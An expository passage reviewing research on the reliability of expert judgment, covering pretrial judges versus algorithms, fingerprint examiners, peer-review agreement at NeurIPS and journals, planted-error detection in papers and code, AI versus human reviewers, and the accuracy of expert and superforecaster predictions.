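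The second row addresses the concern that judges who seemed weak were really trying to prevent the most serious crimes. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer by the economists' measure, which is evidence against the idea that weak judges accepted more misconduct to treat racial groups more equally.

The last row shows how much the result depends on estimating what jailed defendants would have done. The outcomes of released defendants alone can't establish the result. The case for the estimate is that many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the line doesn't have to extend far beyond the data.

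Sampling error also makes both shares uncertain. The 90% has a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 100%. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, which gives a range of about 41% to 97%. Most judges therefore probably, but not certainly, did worse than random release. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify reliably which ones beat the algorithm.

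Two features of the city's system make "skill" harder to interpret. First, many judges set money bail, and the study counts a defendant who can't pay as detained. Some of a judge's apparent errors may reflect which defendants had money, although a judge who sets bail without considering whether the defendant can pay is arguably making a mistake. Second, strong judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. If those measures prevented misconduct, part of these judges' advantage came from managing defendants better rather than predicting their behavior better.

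Evidence from New York City supports the finding that some judges misjudge risk, but it can't confirm the 90% figure. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) studied the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. It allowed for judges having private information about defendants and weighing needless detention against missed court dates differently. It then tested whether any such information and weighting could justify each judge's decisions if the judge had estimated the risks correctly.

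At least 20% of the judges failed this test. They didn't distinguish enough between low-risk and high-risk defendants, and their clearest errors involved people at the two extremes. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, the figure rose to at least 64%. Both figures are minimums because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. They also depend on assumptions about which defendant characteristics a judge may care about for reasons other than risk.

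By contrast, in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, showing the judge an algorithm's risk assessment did not significantly improve decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. The court showed the judge the assessment in a random half of cases. Following the algorithm alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear reduction in the number of people released without bail who then reoffended.

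This conflicts with the mid-Atlantic result less than it seems to. The Dane County algorithm was harsher than the judge, and the trial compared its recommendations with the judge's decisions without holding the release rate fixed. The algorithm may have ranked defendants well but recommended cash bail too often. Still, the trial shows that an algorithm used as designed can do worse than a judge, so the share of judges who do worse than an algorithm will depend on the algorithm and the court.

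### Fingerprint examiners

The correct answer is much more certain in fingerprint comparison, because researchers can collect prints from known fingers. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners, who each compared about 100 print pairs from a pool of 744. Each pair had a latent print, the often smudged or partial kind found at crime scenes, and a clear print from a known person.

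Only five examiners made a false identification, matching prints from different people, and the false identification rate was 0.1%. But 85% made at least one false exclusion, ruling out a person who had left the print, and the false exclusion rate was 7.5%. Caution alone can't explain these exclusions, because examiners who were unsure could call a comparison inconclusive.

Neither count of examiners is good evidence of who is reliable. After setting aside prints they considered unusable, each examiner compared an average of about 35 pairs of prints from the same finger. If all of them had the same 7.5% error rate, about 93% would make at least one false exclusion. The actual share was slightly lower, at 85%, perhaps because some examiners were more error-prone than others or had harder pairs.

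Five examiners made the six false identifications in about 4,000 comparisons of prints from different people. If every examiner had been equally likely to make one, about six examiners would have done so. The test therefore gives no reason to think that those five were worse than their colleagues, and finding out would take thousands of comparisons per examiner. A second examiner is a more practical safeguard. When other participants independently examined the same pairs, their answers exposed all the false identifications and most of the false exclusions.

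## How far do scientific reviewers agree on what is good?

Scientists review one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it and before a funder pays for it. Some of the questions they consider have a right answer, such as whether a proof is valid. But reviewers mainly judge how good the work is, and there is no known right answer to check that against, so most studies of reviewers measure how much they agree, as studies of sentencing do.

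### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, tested its decisions by sending about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Each committee had its own reviewers, nearly always three or more, and an area chair who led the discussion and recommended a decision. Neither committee knew that another was judging the same paper.

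In 2021, the two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of papers, so if both had chosen at random they would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). That makes kappa about 0.34.

The two sets of committees agreed less about which papers to accept than about which to reject. One accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 were on both lists. Random choice would have put about 46 on both. On average, each set rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted, so a rerun of the conference would have replaced about half of its accepted papers. Only 14.9% of rejected papers would have been accepted on a second try.

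The 2014 experiment gave similar results with a smaller sample. The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%, compared with the 37.5% expected by chance), and the second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first accepted. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but consistency did not clearly change.

Many of the disputed papers were close calls. The organisers showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews and got responses about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of responses, they called the paper borderline and said there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. However, on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

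For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the reviews of the copy with better scores, which may have created some disagreement. Only two of those papers were accepted, so this can't explain much of the result.

### Why a stricter conference would be more arbitrary

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out how many accepted papers would change if the conference had accepted more or fewer.

| Share of papers accepted | Replaced on a rerun | Replaced if committees chose at random | Replaced if committees went by scores alone |
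|---|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 40% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% | 49% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 55% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 74% |

The first row adds the rejected papers that area chairs said could move up, and the third removes the accepted papers they said could move down. The last row counts only papers that committees picked for a talk or a "spotlight". There, the committees did 8% better than chance, compared with 35% better at the actual acceptance rate.

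The final column is a rough calculation that shows why this happens. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation alone would cause a rerun to replace about half of the accepted papers at the actual acceptance rate and about three-quarters at the strictest one. Outstanding papers are rare and good ones are common, so many of the papers above a high cutoff are merely good ones that happened to get generous reviewers. A second set of reviewers probably won't be generous to the same papers.

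The actual figures in the two strictest rows are higher than this calculation predicts. For talks and spotlights, one reason may be that the organisers also considered how many people a paper would interest, which is partly a matter of taste.

### Agreement between individual reviewers

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between manuscripts. In studies that reported kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, the average was 0.17. A committee's decisions should be more consistent than a single reviewer's, because they combine several opinions.

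Even these figures may be too high. Small studies tended to report more agreement than large ones, perhaps because journals publish a small study of reviewers only when its result is striking. When Bornmann and colleagues gave large studies more weight, the average intraclass correlation fell to 0.23. They found no significant difference in agreement between scientific disciplines.

More recently, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured reviewer agreement as a human benchmark for their study of AI-generated research ideas, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, most of them in computing. When one paper scored higher than another, with a different reviewer scoring each, they checked whether a second pair of reviewers ranked the two papers the same way. The rankings matched 61.0% of the time, compared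 with 50% expected by chance.

This figure is lower than it would be if the same person had scored both papers, because a strict reviewer can make the better paper look worse. But it fits the older evidence well. If scores follow a bell curve, an intraclass correlation of *r* should produce matching rankings in 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs, which is 61% for an *r* of 0.34.

Grant reviewers have a worse reputation, largely because of one experiment. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement in the scores or written critiques. The estimated intraclass correlation was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

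But the NIH had funded all 25 applications, which put them in roughly the top 18%. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) analysed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and found an intraclass correlation of 0.34, the same as the average for journals. When they included only the top-scoring 69%, or a smaller share, the estimate fell to exactly zero.

That drop overstates the effect, because Erosheva and colleagues picked the best applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. A rough calculation, again assuming bell curves, suggests that if a separate group of reviewers had picked the top 18%, the intraclass correlation would have fallen from 0.34 to somewhere between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on how well that group identified the best applications. Pier and colleagues' result is at or below the bottom of that range. It is good evidence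 that reviewers struggle to rank strong applications, but it doesn't show that they can't tell strong applications from weak ones.

The largest recent study of grant reviews found a level of agreement between these extremes. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Funders average several reviews, so the final score is more stable than a single review.

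### Does the rater matter more than the paper?

Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) make a stronger claim in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*. They studied 239,521 ratings of 193,128 papers by 12,649 raters on H1 Connect, a website where invited experts recommend published biomedical papers and rate them "Good", "Very good" or "Exceptional".

Their simplest model attributes 26% of the variation in ratings to differences in how severe raters were overall (level noise) and 18% to differences between papers, and leaves the rest unexplained.

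The fullest model also uses tags that raters attached to papers, such as "New Finding" or "Good for Teaching". Ward and colleagues condensed the tags into six factors and estimated a personal weight for each rater on each factor, to allow for one rater rewarding novelty more than another. These weights are an attempt to measure pattern noise. In this model, raters explained 61% of the variation (11.5% from severity and 49.5% from the personal weights), while papers and journals together explained 7%.

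The 61% is doubtful because the published figures are inconsistent. The shares for raters, papers and journals add up to 68%, but Ward and colleagues also report that the whole model explained only 42% of the variation. They probably added up how much the personal weights varied without adjusting for how much the six factors varied. If so, the weights explain only about 7% of the variation, and the totals are roughly 28% for raters and 13% for papers and journals. Those totals would be close to the 25% and 15% they found before adding the tags.

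The tags are also a weak measure of what raters value. Each rater chose both the tags and the rating, so a rater who uses "New Finding" only for favorite papers would seem to value novelty highly. When Ward and colleagues randomly shuffled the tag factors, the share explained by personal weights fell to 0.6%. This shows that tags and ratings were linked, but not whether the link came from raters' values or their tagging habits.

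The simpler finding, that raters matter more than papers, faces three other objections:

- **Most papers had one rating.** At least 76% of the papers had only one, and a single rating can't separate a paper's quality from the rater's opinion of it. Ward and colleagues therefore repeated the fullest analysis on about 76,000 ratings, using only papers with at least two raters who had each rated at least two papers. The share explained by severity fell, but the shares for papers and personal weights hardly changed.
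- **Raters chose what to rate.** Someone who writes only about outstanding papers will look lenient. Funders assign applications to reviewers, and there severity seems to matter much less. Hesselberg and colleagues found that removing every reviewer's usual leniency or severity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%.
- **The papers were all good.** Every paper had passed peer review, and an expert had then thought it worth recommending. Suppose the quality of biomedical papers in general varies twice as much, measured by standard deviation, and the raters behave the same way. The papers' share in the simplest model would rise from 18% to about 47%, and the raters' share would fall from 26% to about 17%.

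Ward and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range of quality among the papers and point out that some important assessments also cover a narrow range, such as the exercise that grades British universities' research. Their result is best read as evidence about ranking good papers, where a rating probably depends more on the rater than on the paper. It doesn't show that this is true of science generally.

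### Poor judgment or different values?

Low agreement would be less worrying if reviewers were competent but valued different things. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, argue that grant reviewers disagree mainly because they give different weight to originality, feasibility and the applicant's record. Bornmann and colleagues cite a related argument that an editor who picks reviewers with different expertise should expect them to disagree, and that too much agreement suggests some reviewers are redundant.

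Some evidence suggests that reviewers don't disagree only because they know too little about the work. The NeurIPS organisers asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, and the co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time. They presumably knew those papers far better than any reviewer did, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists in an application's field to agree more than other reviewers, but the specialists disagreed roughly 15% more. However, they may also have received the most complex applications.

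Reviewers also use scores differently. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier says that each reviewer was consistent about how weaknesses affected the score, but that reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. That is closer to a difference in threshold than in skill.

Different values can't fully explain why reviewers disagree. If reviewers saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently, they should agree more about each criterion than about the overall score. But Erosheva and colleagues cite research that found similar or worse agreement on criteria such as originality and methodology. Some of the NeurIPS disputes also arose because one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed.

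Two kinds of test could separate the two explanations. The first is to ask reviewers factual questions with known answers, for example by planting errors in a paper. A reviewer who misses a false proof has made a mistake, whatever their values. The second is to have the same reviewers score the same work again months later. Scores based on stable values should be similar both times, unlike careless or random ones, but similar scores don't rule out mistakes because a reviewer can be consistently wrong.

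The third is to check whose scores best predict how the research turns out. So far, researchers have mostly done this for panels rather than individuals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which those with worse scores had fewer citations and patents. But a reanalysis found that nearly all the predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Scores between the top 2% and the top 20%, the usual funding cutoff, predicted almost nothing.

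That makes it hard to identify the best reviewers from results alone. If even a panel's score barely predicts which of two fundable projects will do better, a single reviewer would need to score a very large number of projects before we could tell skill from luck. Citations are also a poor measure of quality, and funding itself helps a project succeed. The existing studies show that a different reviewer would often have given a different answer, but because of these problems they can't show what share of reviewers have good judgment.

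## How many errors do reviewers of papers and code find?

Researchers can test reviewers more directly by planting errors in a paper or program and counting how many each reviewer reports. They know where the errors are, so a missed error counts as a mistake even if every reviewer misses it. But these tests usually measure only sensitivity, the share of planted errors a reviewer finds, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would score 100%.

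### Planted errors in medical papers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They disguised three published reports of randomised trials, inserted nine major and five minor errors in each, and sent them several months apart to about 600 reviewers. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study.

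*What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later report on the same trial, found that the 607 reviewers of the first paper caught an average of 2.58 of its nine major errors, or 29%. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0. The error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but more than 60% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection missed it.

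Reviewers varied widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers and peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one reviewer in six found five or more of the nine errors. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of spotting each error, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a standard deviation of about 1.3 errors, so the middle 80% of reviewers would average between one and four errors on a paper like this. Scores on a single paper can't show whether these differences last, since a reviewer who found one error may have been busy that week.

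In an earlier *BMJ* trial, described by the journal's editor in the editorial *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), researchers put eight errors into a paper and received 221 reviews. The median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. In a later article, also titled *Peer review*, Smith (2006) adds that nobody found all the errors in any of the journal's studies.

Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some stopped looking once they had found enough to recommend rejecting the paper. But the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than the others.

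The results are less alarming for an editor who only needs to know whether to accept or reject a paper. The papers were poor enough that reviewers should have recommended rejection, and 76% of the untrained reviewers did so for the second paper despite finding an average of only 2.13 major errors. An overseer who has to correct a piece of work needs to find far more of its errors.

### Does training help?

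Schroter and colleagues had randomly assigned the reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training.

| Training | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, two to three months after the training, the trained reviewers found on average almost one more error than the untrained group. By the third paper, about six months later, the untrained group had partly caught up, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. Even the best group missed more than 60% of the major errors.

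Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review of ten randomised trials, concludes that training may lead to little or no improvement in the quality of reviews, and that most of the evidence warrants little confidence. Its only result on error detection comes from one trial with 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Those numbers match the results for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial, so they appear to be the same data rather than independent support.

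These findings all concern short training. Schroter and colleagues mention observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. But the overview *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* describes a study in which researchers found that no type of formal training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed. They recommended that journals routinely rate the reviews they receive, which would identify strong reviewers even if the reason for their strength is unknown.

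### How many criticisms are sound?

A reviewer can also waste an author's time with criticisms that are wrong or trivial. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

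| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best human, but more of their correct criticisms were significant. On the combined measure, all three models beat the worst human, and GPT-5.2 also beat the best one. The other two models scored higher than the best human too, but by margins small enough to be due to chance. Newer models have come out since, so these scores may understate what AI reviewers can do now.

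The comparison probably favors the AI models in one respect. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. A reviewer who can make only five points can leave out the doubtful ones, although Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap. In absolute numbers rather than percentages, the best humans received 544 ratings of correct, significant and well supported, and GPT-5.2 received 259.

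The gap of 12 percentage points between the best and worst human reviewers is also hard to interpret, because luck could explain much of it. If three equally good reviewers each made about nine criticisms, luck alone would put more than 25 points between the highest and lowest scores. Luck should matter less here, because the scientists chose the best and worst reviewers on overall quality rather than on this score.

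The scientists' ratings of the criticisms are also expert judgments. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time and on its significance only 60% of the time. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.28 for correctness, which is low partly because most of the criticisms were rated correct.

### Do two reviewers find the same problems?

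Kim and colleagues also compared the criticisms that different human reviewers made of the same paper. 26% of one reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review. When each criticism from one reviewer was paired with each criticism from the other, only about 3% of the pairs matched. This second figure understates the overlap, because even two identical lists of nine criticisms would match in only 9 of 81 pairs, or 11%.

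This is close to the 29% of planted errors that the *BMJ* reviewers found. If every reviewer independently reported about a quarter of a paper's problems, a second reviewer would repeat about a quarter of the first one's points. Each reviewer may in fact find less than a quarter of the problems, since both are likely to notice the obvious ones, which increases the overlap. However, some criticisms are matters of opinion, and reviewers with different expertise will look at different parts of a paper, so omitting a point isn't always an oversight.

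The AI models repeated one another about seven times as much as the humans did, with 21% of pairs making the same point. Their reviews were half as long, which inflates that percentage. After a rough adjustment for length, the AI models overlapped about three times as much as the humans.

### Flaws in computer code

Many software teams have a colleague read each change to a program before they adopt it. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) cites a survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft, who named finding defects as the main reason for these reviews. But *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents have made human inspection obsolete, summarizes research showing that reviewers' comments are mostly about style, small improvements and what the code is meant to do. Still, 85% of the research software engineers who responded in *Peer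 Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) agreed that review reduces bugs.

Both views could be right, because reviewers might catch many bugs while commenting mostly on style. But surveys and comment counts can't show how many bugs reviewers missed or which reviewers missed them, so researchers need code with known flaws to find out.

In 2013, researchers reported hiring 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known security flaws. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Some of the variation in how many real flaws they found may therefore reflect how readily they reported a suspected flaw, or how hard they looked, rather than skill. Counting only real flaws would make developers who reported anything suspicious look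 more skilled than they were.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues ran a larger experiment online, reported in *Less is More* (2022). Their 150 participants were mostly working engineers, and 65% reviewed code every day. Each reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website, in which the researchers had planted two flaws. When a database error occurred, the code wrote the user's email address and unprotected password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

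The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. They gave one group no special instructions and told the other three to look for security problems. Two of those three also received a checklist.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
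| The same, with a checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

One sentence of instruction raised reviewers' average detection rate from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, while the checklists added no significant benefit. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds, not detection rates.

The published totals also show that, of the 117 reviewers who knew to look for security problems, about 42 found both flaws and about 33 found neither. If finding one flaw had been unrelated to finding the other, those numbers would have been about 34 and 24. Some reviewers were therefore more skilled or more careful than others. If being reliable means finding both flaws, only about 36% were reliable on this task.

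### Why reviewers miss errors

The experiment gives the best evidence that reviewers miss flaws partly because they don't think finding them is their job. Reviewers received the instruction at random, so differences in skill can't easily explain its effect. When those who didn't receive it explained why they had missed the logged password, they most often said they had focused on something other than security. Some thought security was someone else's responsibility. An employer who tests reviewers without telling them what to look for may therefore learn more about their habits than their ability.

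*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* points out that most journals don't tell reviewers what they expect, and that reviewers caught only 19% of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Early-career researchers who used a tool based on a reporting checklist caught 84%. They also wrongly flagged 37% of the adequately reported items, compared with 20% for the usual reviewers, so part of their advantage came from a lower threshold for flagging problems.

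But instructions can't replace knowledge. Of the programmers who were looking for security problems, 38% still missed the use of MD5. In the group that received only the instruction, most of those who explained why they missed it said they lacked the knowledge or experience. The two security engineers who tried the task before the experiment each found both flaws. The only uninstructed reviewer to find the logged password worked at a bank that warned its staff about this kind of mistake. Years of professional experience did not significantly predict finding either flaw.

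An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), tested 146 participants on code that failed to check what users typed into it. Many who missed the flaw at first found it after learning that the code had a vulnerability, but many others still couldn't find it unless the code made a familiar kind of attack obvious.

Time seems to matter too, though the evidence is weaker because reviewers chose how long to spend, and the more conscientious ones may have both spent longer and read more carefully. In *Less is More*, reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the logged password, and those with longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither pattern was statistically significant for MD5. The reason may be that reviewers either recognize MD5 as unsafe or don't, but have to follow the code step by step to see that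 it logs a password. Extra time may not be enough for reviewers of papers. According to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, they seldom have the data or code they would need to check an analysis.

The effect of familiarity with the code is the least clear. Braz and colleagues wrote new code for their experiment so that nobody would have an advantage, so their results describe reviewers who had never seen the program. One participant saw nothing wrong with the use of MD5 because they expected another part of the software to control that setting. A colleague who knew the whole program might have known whether it did, but might also have trusted the program too much to check.

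## How accurate are experts' forecasts, and is their confidence justified?

Forecasts are easier to check than most expert judgments because researchers can eventually compare them with what happened, without needing a panel to judge them. Forecasters also often state a probability, so researchers can measure their confidence as well as their accuracy. Both matter in an overseer, because one who is wrong but certain will let through an error that an unsure overseer could have flagged and passed to someone else.

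### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually judge forecasters by their average Brier score over many forecasts. The Brier score is the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who says an event is 90% likely, and therefore 10% likely not to happen:

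- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.42, while one who says 90% can expect 0.50, which is no better than always saying 50%.

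*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) explains that the Brier score rewards both calibration (how well confidence matches results) and discrimination. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't, much as a radiologist tells sick patients from healthy ones. Suppose three people forecast the weather for 100 days, 20 of which are rainy.

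| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% every day | 0.32 |
| B | 80% on 20 days (16 rainy) and 5% on the other 80 (4 rainy) | 0.14 |
| C | 100% and 0% on the same days as B | 0.16 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. C is overconfident but still scores far better than A, because C can tell wet days from dry ones. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show whether an expert knows anything useful.

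### Political experts

The best-known test of expert forecasters is a two-decade study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected 82,361 forecasts (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience, according to Collins's summary, *Expert Political judgment*.

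The experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but did barely better, if at all, than well-informed people from outside the field. Neither the experts nor these outsiders did well compared with simple statistical rules. On questions with three possible outcomes (things get better, stay the same or get worse), Tschoegl and Armstrong report that forecasters often did worse than they would have by giving each outcome a one-in-three chance. Collins says the experts did slightly better than that.

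Overconfidence could produce this result even if experts know more than someone guessing at random, though commentators often take it to mean that they don't. Imagine an expert who picks the right one of three outcomes half the time, compared with a third of the time for a guesser. If the expert gives the favored outcome 50% and each of the others 25%, the average Brier score is 0.63, which is better than the 0.67 for giving all three equal probabilities. If the same expert, knowing just as much, instead says 90%, 5% and 5%, the average is 0.87, which is worse than the score for equal probabilities.

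Tetlock's experts were overconfident. He says in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

Tetlock divided the experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who explain the world with one big theory. Foxes were usually more accurate, although they didn't beat the simple rules either. Tetlock says that the media prefer pundits who sound certain, and that these pundits forecast worse on average. An audience that chooses experts by how confident they sound will therefore tend to choose less accurate ones.

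Tetlock's study probably understates what experts can do. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the study didn't reward accuracy, and that Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part, so nobody publicly won or lost. Some questions were also very hard. Tetlock, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, writes that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance for events five years away.

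### Superforecasters

In 2011, a US intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament that rewarded accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers, beat four other university-based groups. It started with 2,246 volunteers, who needed a bachelor's degree but no expertise in the subjects of the questions. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about credentialed experts, but they are some of the best evidence on whether good forecasters stay good.

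The volunteers estimated the probability of events such as the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update their estimates until the question closed. Mellers and colleagues compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question, so nobody could gain by choosing easy questions. After the first year, which had 85 scored questions, they selected the five best forecasters from each of 12 experimental groups. These 60 people, roughly the top 2%, became "superforecasters" and spent the next year in five elite teams.

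If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but this didn't happen. The table gives average Brier scores for that year's questions by how long each question had been open.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
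| Ordinary teams, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In a question's first week, the superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in its last week. A later paper from the project, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that superforecasters kept their lead two years in a row.

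The first-year scores may still have reflected some luck. AI Impacts, citing Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next. If scores follow a bell curve, people in the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and at that correlation they would be expected to average only 1.6 the next year. About a quarter of them would be expected to stay in the top 2%, but roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status.

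Working in teams with other strong forecasters probably made up the difference, and being called superforecasters may also have made them try harder. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't yet tested how well superforecasters would do without the label, or ordinary forecasters if told they were special. The correlation of 0.65 is therefore better evidence of lasting individual differences than the superforecasters' unbroken lead. That correlation is high for volunteers, whose free time and enthusiasm can change from year to year.

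According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems have since caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In a summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but chance could easily explain the margin. Accuracy varied even among these professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four of the ten beat every individual AI forecaster.

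### Specialists and superforecasters on the same questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison between subject experts and superforecasters. In 2022, 169 people from the two groups forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

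However, good forecasters may have had little chance to stand out on these questions. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend.

The similar averages also hide some large differences between the groups.

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
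|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It did | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Results on four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad | Faster progress than expected | 9.7% average chance of the actual results | 24.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

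The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in every row of the table, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. AI experts may have understood their field better, but we'd also expect this pattern if specialists in any technology tend to be optimistic about it.

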